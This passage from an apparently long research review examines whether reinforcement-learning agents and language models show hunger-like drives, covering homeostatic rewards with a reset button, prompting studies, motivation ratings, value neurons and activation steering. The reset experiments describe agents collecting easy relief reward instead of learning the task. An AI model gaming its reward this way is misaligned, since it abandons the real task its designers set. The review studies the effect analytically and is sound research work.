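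because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, which is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent can earn more relief only after its needs have grown, and the growth costs as much as the relief pays. Counting later rewards for less doesn't raise the limit. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, two steps give

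(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) = D₀ − (1 − γ)D₁ − γD₂

and longer episodes only subtract more terms. Keramati and Gutkin used the same cancellation to prove that, with γ below 1, an animal that maximizes relief also keeps its total discounted drive as low as possible.

Solving the task therefore yields more reward than anything an agent can do without solving it. Suppose an agent presses the reset at the start of DoorKey, which yields 0.75, and then takes the shortest route, typically 17 steps. Its needs grow back to at most about 0.11 each, which subtracts less than 0.04, and reaching the goal adds about 0.97, for a total of about 1.7. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, with γ at 0.99. In every setting where the agents had a reset, the best solution found yielded at least 1.46 on every layout.

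### Satisfied agents that never learned the task

Each setting had 20 runs with different random seeds. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training. "Rescaling" in the table means PPO standardized the advantages within each small batch, much as GRPO does within a group of answers.

| Task | Growth per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
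|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, all runs | | | **71 of 80** | **2 of 80** |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | **20 of 20** | **0 of 20** |

Metoyer wrote down the predictions before training. From the third of five rounds on, each prediction file also had a digital fingerprint, which shows that nobody altered the file afterwards but doesn't show when Metoyer made it. The results supported 14 of 23 hypotheses. For KeyCorridor, Metoyer had expected about 6 of the 20 runs with a reset to succeed, but fewer did.

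In DoorKey the agents' choices were almost random, with an average entropy close to the maximum for seven actions. They did not press the reset over and over, like a rat with a lever wired to its brain. An agent choosing at random would press the reset on 14 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 percent with slow growth and rescaling, and on 27 percent with fast growth. They had learned to adjust their pressing to how fast their needs grew, but little else. They usually picked up the key at some point in an episode of more than 600 steps, but opened the door in only about one episode in six.

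Metoyer offers an explanation that the experiments did not test. An almost random agent satisfies its needs easily, because it presses the reset every few steps by accident and so collects nearly all of the 0.75. The trained agents got 93 to 96 percent of it. The agent therefore has little left to learn from its needs, mostly when to press. The goal reward arrives rarely, and rescaling sets its size relative to the many small rewards for relief. Nearly all the agents did reach the goal by chance early in training, but of the 77 runs that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

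The drive formula suggests another cause. Without a reset, an agent that picks up the key early in an episode relieves a grasping need of about 0.5 and earns a reward of about 0.25, which draws it toward the next stage of the task. If it has recently pressed the reset and the need is 0.1, the reward is only 0.01. In behavior analysis terms, the reset is an abolishing operation for keys and doors because it makes them less rewarding.

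This can't be the full explanation when rescaling is on. Agents with no needs, rewarded only for the task, solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. If the reset only made keys and doors worthless, agents with a reset should have done about as well, but they solved it in 1 of 20. So the rewards for relief probably interfered with learning. With rescaling off, agents without needs solved it in 0 of 20 runs, so the loss of those rewards would be enough to explain the failure.

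Penalizing each press of the reset led agents to solve the task again. In DoorKey, with slow growth and rescaling on, agents solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of either 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. The first press of an episode gives 0.75 in relief, but an agent that solves the task gets most of that relief anyway. For a simplified DoorKey that requires no exploration, Metoyer calculated that a reset without a penalty adds only 0.012 to the best possible return. The best strategy there still presses once at a penalty of 0.01 but never at 0.1. All these results come from one configuration of PPO. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random choices, which could matter a great deal because the agents' choices stayed so random.

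### Needs that grow back

Needs that grew over time, as an animal's hunger does, did not hurry the agents along, although Metoyer had expected them to. Without a reset, agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved DoorKey after a median of about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew. Agents with a growth rate of 1/640 were the fastest, at 222,000. Successful episodes took about 20 steps in all three groups. Metoyer concludes that the needs had helped by rewarding useful stages of the task once, and that letting them grow back added nothing. The cancellation in the sum makes this less surprising. Completely relieving a need that has grown from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.81 instead of 0.25, but the growth has already reduced the agent's reward by the difference of 0.56.

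Faster growth of the needs did change behavior in DoorKey when rescaling was on. At 1/40 per step, 9 of 20 agents without a reset repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, and at 1/30, 18 of 20 did. This kept the grasping need low while the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and it reduced the agents' total reward. No agent did this with rescaling off, and the agents in KeyCorridor stopped doing it during training.

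Keramati and Gutkin had left open how to treat rewards such as novelty, which have no obvious set point in the body. Metoyer's need to explore is one attempt to address this, but it did poorly on its own. Agents with only this need solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when the need grew at the slowest rate, and in none when it grew at a rate of 1/160. With a simple bonus for views they had seldom seen in the current episode, agents solved it in 17 of 20 runs.

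### Asking language models to keep a quantity near a target

A language model can read a description of a need and respond to it without any training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The prompt told the model that it was an agent living in a simulation. At each step it read the current state, answered with a number or a pair of numbers, and then read its reward. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each kind of problem:

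- **One target.** The model chose how many potatoes to eat to hold one bodily quantity near its target, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down.
- **Two targets.** The model did the same for two independent quantities.
- **Diminishing returns.** The model divided up to ten units per step between two goals, and each goal paid less the more it had already received.
- **Sustainability.** The model harvested potatoes that grew back faster if it left more of them in the ground.

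Both models mostly managed one target. With two, they often began well and then raised one quantity far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini gave the second quantity 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept increasing the amount until it was giving 325 units at a time. The quantity ended 10,978 units above its target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the other quantity as neglected, but in the steps they print from this trial, the model was still regulating it correctly. It stayed within 10 units of its target, and on the last step, when it was 6 units short, the model gave it exactly 6.

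The models drifted in a similar way on the diminishing-returns problem. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku first split its ten units 3 to 7 between the goals, moved to an even split, and then gave all ten to the first goal from the 11th step until the end. A hint about the benefit of balance improved the results but did not prevent every failure. On the sustainability problem, one model harvested too little and the other somewhat too much. Pihlakas and Kuriakose show selected failures without giving failure rates, so it is hard to say how common each pattern was.

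They suggest that a confused model may fall back on maximizing without limit, as reinforcement learning does by default, and that it may also imitate its own earlier answers. Imitation seems the simpler explanation, since language models are trained to continue patterns, and 15, 20, 25 is an easy one. To attribute the behavior to reinforcement learning, one would want to compare a model before and after its reward training, which this experiment did not do. The experiment also didn't change the model's weights. The rewards were text in the conversation, so the results concern how a model acts on information about a need and can't show whether a need changes what the model learns from reward.

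### Where the need sits

The reward function for Metoyer's agents uses their needs to set the reward for relief, and the network also receives those needs as input.

This design passes the supply test more clearly than anything in ordinary language-model training. Relief lowers a need and time without relief raises it, without the agent having to forget anything. Under a KL penalty, a break from reward restores the reward's effect only by undoing some of the learning. The reset is less lifelike. Water delivered to the stomach satisfied thirsty animals without rewarding them, but resetting the agent's need also rewards the agent, because the reward is calculated directly from the need, with nothing like taste in between.

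The agent passes the effect test if the key counts as the reward, because the same key produces 0.25 in one state of need and 0.01 in another. It fails if the reward is the number that reaches the learning algorithm, since 0.01 has the same effect whichever state of need produced it. Treating the key as the reward seems closer to the animal case, where the pellet stays the same and its value depends on the state of the animal's body.

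A trainer who wanted to give a language model such a need would also have to consider the training algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can cancel the effect of a need, just as it can cancel the flattening of a reward that levels off. If some answers in a group are rewarded for relieving the need and the rest get zero, the successful answers get the same advantage whether the reward is 0.09 or 0.01, so the model learns the same amount whether it is hungry or sated.

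The reward from the key depends on the agent's need, not on what it expects, so two agents that both expected nothing would get different prediction errors from the same key if their needs differed. With experience, though, PPO can learn how much relief to expect at each level of need. The agent then learns little from the key even when its need is high, like the hungry rat that fully expects its meal.

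The second location matters for the behavior test. If only the reward function tracked the need, the agent could act differently when the need was high only by inferring it from other things it saw. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) also receive their own internal condition as input. The decisive check would be to freeze a trained agent, set its grasping need by hand to 0.1 or 0.9, and count how often it goes for the key, but Metoyer does not report this. The different rates of pressing at slow and fast growth don't settle the matter, because they came from separately trained agents.

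The language models in *BioBlue* come close to passing that check, since their weights were frozen and they often added more to a quantity when it was further below its target. But the prompt specified that the quantity had a target, and no one had trained the models with potatoes as the reward. They could pass by following the instructions, without needing the quantity themselves.

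## Motivational prompts and internal signals of expected reward

A language model can respond to reward without any change to its weights. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each answer, then put all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt and asked for another answer. The answers improved as this record grew, even when the model scored its own answers. Because the weights stayed the same, a new conversation without the record would lose the improvement.

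Experiments on models with fixed weights can show whether a condition changes a model's behavior (the subject of the behavior test) or its internal signals of expected reward. Because no reward updates the weights in these experiments, they can't show whether a later reward would change the weights more under that condition.

### Asking models how motivated they are

*Motivation in Large Language Models* studies chatbots with a questionnaire, much as a psychologist might study people. The researchers wrote 1,305 small tasks, from explaining a piece of code to counting from one to a billion, and asked five models to rate their motivation to do each one on a scale up to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

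The ratings were consistent. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of 0.88. Llama was the least consistent, and its two ratings of a task differed by 16 points on average, compared with about 5 for the others. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive ones low ratings.

The ratings also predicted choices. In separate sessions, the models had to choose which task to carry out from each of 1,500 pairs. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average. The strength of this link varied greatly between models. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o would choose a task rated ten points higher than the alternative about 75 percent of the time, compared with only 55 percent for Llama.

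The models then did the tasks, and GPT-4o graded the answers on seven qualities, including effort. Motivation ratings correlated with the average grade at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked for them, so they accounted for 11 to 17 percent of the variation in grades. The correlations with effort alone were similar, and those with answer length were lower, at 0.18 to 0.30.

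These correlations are weak evidence that motivation improves performance. GPT-4o graded its own answers along with the others, and it could judge only how much effort an answer appeared to show. A bigger problem is the task list, which included 169 tasks that call for physical action and 70 that a chatbot should refuse. A model could rate many of these low and then do them badly simply because it recognized what it can't or shouldn't do. In a separate set of questions, the models' confidence that they could complete a task correlated at 0.78 with their motivation to do it. A better test would compare tasks that a model can do equally well.

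### Promises, threats and discouragement

The researchers also tried ten opening lines that had nothing to do with the content of the task. Eight should motivate a person, by appealing to money, competition, guilt or a sense of purpose, for example. The other two described the task as meaningless or futile. When one task in a pair came with such a line, the models' choices changed considerably:

| Line attached to one of the two tasks | Average share of choices for that task | Range across the five models |
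|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 48.1–51.1% |
| A $1,000 reward | 81.1% | 67.9–95.1% |
| Punishment | 62.1% | 43.2–78.6% |
| Futility | 12.5% | 0.7–24.7% |

In all five models, both discouraging lines reduced judged effort, overall grade and answer length once the model was doing a task. The motivating lines raised the models' ratings of their own motivation but improved effort or performance only in some models. Threatening to take money away had a stronger effect than offering it, except in Llama.

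The discouraging lines may have worked as instructions. The futility line ends with "there is no point in trying hard", and a model trained to do what users want could reasonably treat this as a request for a short answer.

The promise of money resembles the light over the lever because it signals that a reward is available, while the futility line signals that none is. Neither changes how much the reward is worth to the model. To imitate hunger, the prompts would have to keep the $1,000 offer the same and vary the need for it, perhaps by telling the model in one condition that it is penniless and in another that it is rich. The behavior test also applies to behavior that has earned the reward before, and there is no reason to think any of these models had ever earned money for a summary or a poem.

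### Describing motivation as people do

Language models learn from human writing, which includes much about which tasks people find tedious. The ratings could therefore be imitations of what people say about themselves.

The researchers asked 162 people to rate 60 of the tasks. Some judged how motivated a typical person would be, and others how motivated an AI system would be. The models' own ratings correlated with the judgments about people at 0.47 and with the judgments about AI at 0.39, although the two kinds of human judgment did not detectably correlate with each other. People expected humans, but not AI systems, to be keen on volunteering at an animal shelter, and the models reported high motivation for it.

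A chatbot can't walk a dog, so imitation seems the best explanation of that answer. The researchers similarly suggest that models learn about human motivation from text and pick up expectations about AI in later training, but they did not test this. They claim only that the models behave as if they were motivated.

A model could pass the behavior test by imitation, because the test concerns what the model does and not why. A model that convincingly imitated a discouraged worker would do less work. But the effect test depends on the training algorithm, which doesn't imitate anyone. The study did not address whether a reward changes the weights less while the model is writing like a discouraged worker.

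An experiment could test whether encouragement makes reward more effective by training three copies of a model on the same fixed set of answers, with the same advantages. The first copy's prompt would include an encouraging line, the second's a discouraging line, and the third's an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The experimenter would then test all three copies without any added line. The answers would need to be about equally probable under each line, because the policy gradient is larger for tokens to which the model assigns lower probability. If the encouraged copy still changed more, encouragement would have made the reward more effective.

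Zhang and colleagues came closest to this. During GRPO training, they listed the scoring rules in the prompts, such as 2 points for a correct answer and −1.5 for a readable but wrong one. They then tested the models on logic puzzles without the rules. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 13 percent of the puzzles before training, 51 percent after ordinary training, and 63 percent after training with the rules in the prompts. A model with 14 billion parameters solved 72 percent after ordinary training and 83 percent after training with the rules, while the smallest model improved only from 14 to 17 percent.

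However, the rules give information about what will score well and don't change how much a score is worth. Each model also trained on its own answers, so the rules may have helped by leading it to produce better answers, which were then rewarded. The rules did not help an untrained model, but a model trained without them did slightly better when given them, so they may have become useful partway through training.

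### Signals of expected success

What a model writes about its motivation may be imitation, but researchers can also look for estimates of reward in its internal activity. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that a small set of neurons carries information about how likely the model is to succeed, and that another small set carries information about changes in that likelihood. A "neuron" here is one of the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The paper calls the two sets value neurons and dopamine neurons, after brain cells that seem to do similar things.

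The change in likelihood is a temporal-difference error, a form of prediction error that a learner can calculate before the final reward arrives. It is the new estimate of reward minus the previous one. Suppose that a model has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, finds a good approach, makes a mistake, and finally gives a wrong answer:

| Point in the solution | Expected reward | Temporal-difference error |
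|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | |
| After finding the approach | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| After the mistake | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Wrong answer, reward of 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

The errors add up to −0.4, which is the reward received minus the reward expected at the start. (The full formula also discounts later rewards, but in this work the discount was negligible.)

To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe made its predictions from one layer's activity, before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least, and its predictions remained about as good with less than 1 percent of the inputs.

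The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one problem that a model would solve and one that it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 67 percent of the time on average across four models and two tests. Ranking the problems by question length was right 62 percent of the time, and for one model it beat the probe on both tests. At the end of an answer, the probe was generally right more than 80 percent of the time.

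To find the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues first estimated the model's chance of success after each paragraph of a solution by having it finish the solution several times from that point. They then trained a second probe to predict changes in this estimate, using only paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.3. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model. In their examples, a single unit's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error. Using the probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates gave three models an average score of 72.3 percent on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 66.1 percent when the choice was random.

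Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1 percent of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on the same problems fell from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37.0 percent, depending on the layer. Switching off the same number of random units made almost no difference. Switching off value neurons also hurt performance on two other reasoning tests but had little effect on the recall of facts.

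This suggests that the units matter for reasoning, but not that the model reasons badly because it has lost its expectation of reward. A mathematical solution is much longer than the answer to a factual question, so damage has more chances to cause a mistake. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and acknowledge that some of the units may matter because their activity is unusually large.

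Reward training apparently did not create these units. About 44 percent of the top 1 percent of units in a reward-trained model were also in the top 1 percent of the model it came from, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), also found reward-related activity in a model trained only to predict the next token. When Llama 3 70B solved simple reward problems in its prompt, some of its activity closely matched temporal-difference errors, and interventions on that activity confirmed that it played a part in the calculation.

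The name "dopamine neurons" could mislead readers about these neurons' role in learning, because in many accounts of the brain the dopamine signal helps determine how much an animal learns. GRPO, however, calculates the advantage without using the model's own estimate of success. The neurons' signals are therefore evidence about what a model expects, but nothing so far shows that they control what it learns.

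### Do the signals depend on recent reward?

A signal related to hunger should change with the supply of reward, even when the chance of success stays the same. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Demircan and colleagues report testing this.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, came closer to the question because they built their measure from a record of rewards. They used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They took the first paragraph written after the player discovered the rule and compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied it. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that they call the value axis.

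Activity along this direction was higher when the model was confident of its answer to a competition problem and dropped just before it changed its approach. Jiang and colleagues also raised or lowered the activity artificially, a technique called steering. Raising it made the model change its approach less often and write code with fewer comments, while lowering it had the opposite effects.

Past training also affected the signal. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 models to prefer a particular word by optimizing them directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word had the highest value among the options 21 percent of the time before this training, about what chance would give, and 36 percent afterward. Asking a trained model to use its preferred word in variable names also made its code shorter, as steering had done.

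Training that favored a word made it more valuable, which looks like ordinary learning. Satiation should eventually have made it less valuable. The study did not vary the amount of recent reward separately from the chance of success, and a player who has just earned +1 usually also knows the rule.

An experimenter could separate the two by measuring the signal in the copies proposed for the expectation test, which have equal success but very different amounts of past reward. To test whether the signal also affects learning, an experimenter could steer it up in one copy and down in another while the algorithm applies the same advantages to the same answers. If one copy had changed more than the other once the steering ended, that would mean the signal had altered the reward's effect, provided the answers had been equally probable in both copies.

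### A state that changes later choices

Researchers can also use steering to create an internal condition and test whether it changes behavior. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) did this with a condition that people would call good or bad. They compared a model's activity on passages about states such as contentment and relief with its activity on passages about states such as dread and frustration, then used the difference to steer the model.

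The model then described visits to two zones with meaningless names. During the visits to one zone, the experimenters steered the model's activity in the good or the bad direction. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in. Five of seven models were more likely to choose the steered zone after good steering and less likely after bad steering. The effect held even when the text was identical in every condition and only the model's stored internal results for that text differed.

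In another experiment, an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters could use a tool to cancel the steering that experimenters applied to it. It canceled strong negative steering on about 35 percent of turns and half-strength negative steering on 21 percent. It canceled positive steering on 4 to 5 percent of turns and steering in random directions on about 7 percent. It seldom gave itself positive steering when it had the chance.

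This is the clearest case of an internal state, rather than a sentence in the prompt, changing what a frozen model does. It resembles the headache that makes a person turn off the stereo, but the experimenters imposed the state, and it had nothing to do with a shortage of reward. In three models, the model's own choice also changed about as much when the steered passages described a visit to the zone by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visit. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the good or bad quality attaches mainly to the zone rather than to the visitor.

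Across versions of the OLMo model, the effect on choice was nearly absent before the model learned to follow instructions and emerged mainly during preference training. So earlier training can make a model responsive to such a state, but nobody has yet shown that such a state changes how much the model learns from later training. The experiment to test this would be the same as for the value axis, with good and bad steering in place of high and low confidence.

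### Worth compared with the alternatives

The value of a reward can also depend on the other options available. In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral in the spring of 2024 on five gambling tasks designed for people.

In one task, eight imaginary slot machines were grouped into four fixed pairs. The model repeatedly chose between the two machines in a pair, and the prompt listed what both had paid. The model was then tested on new pairings, with no further payouts. A model that simply averaged the payouts in its prompt would always choose the better machine.

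The models often didn't choose the machine that paid more. One machine paid $18 on average and had been the better of its pair, while another paid $33 and had been the worse of its pair. When the record explicitly compared the payouts within each pair, three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine. In a shorter version with two pairs, GPT-4 chose between machines that paid $18 and $21, and it picked the $21 machine in one of 57 runs.

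Adding the comparisons to the record raised average accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent but lowered it on the new pairings from 77 to 73 percent. The models showed a significant bias toward relative value in four of the five tasks with the comparisons and in two without them.

Hayes and colleagues described the choices with a formula for the worth of a payout:

worth = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

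Both values run from 0 to 1. The absolute value places the payout on the range of all payouts so far, and the relative value places it on the range of the current pair. The average ω was 0.11 with the plain record and 0.26 with the comparisons. Taking an overall range of $12 to $39, and supposing that the better machine in each pair always pays more, the formula gives:

| Average payout | Place in its pair | Absolute value | Worth at ω = 0.11 | Worth at ω = 0.26 |
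|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | Better | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| $21 | Worse | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| $33 | Worse | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The $18 machine overtakes the $21 machine at an ω of 0.10 but overtakes the $33 machine only above 0.36, so the average ω can't explain the most extreme choices by itself. The fitted models also learned about three times as fast from payouts that confirmed their earlier choices as from payouts that contradicted them, which would favor machines that usually won.

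The bias also appeared in a Gemma model trained only to predict text, so it does not depend on reward training. In earlier work by Hayes and colleagues, telling models to estimate the average payouts before choosing almost eliminated the bias. It therefore looks more like a shortcut in calculation than an appetite.

The model valued the $18 machine more because it had been paired with a worse one, regardless of how much money the model had collected, so this is not deprivation. In training, the effect is more like GRPO's advantage, which also gives a correct answer more weight when the answers sampled with it are wrong. But GRPO uses that comparison to update the model's weights, while in the gambling tasks the comparison affected only choices.

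To look for effects of deprivation in these tasks, an experimenter could keep the pairs the same and vary how much the model wins beforehand. Some runs would begin with many payouts from an unrelated machine and others with none, with all payouts in the same range so that the early winnings did not change the scale. If the model chose the higher-paying machine less often after many payouts, that would be something like satiation. To test for an effect on learning, the experimenter would have to update the weights of a separate copy of the model after each history, rewarding the same choice with the same advantage, and then compare the two copies with the history removed from the prompt.
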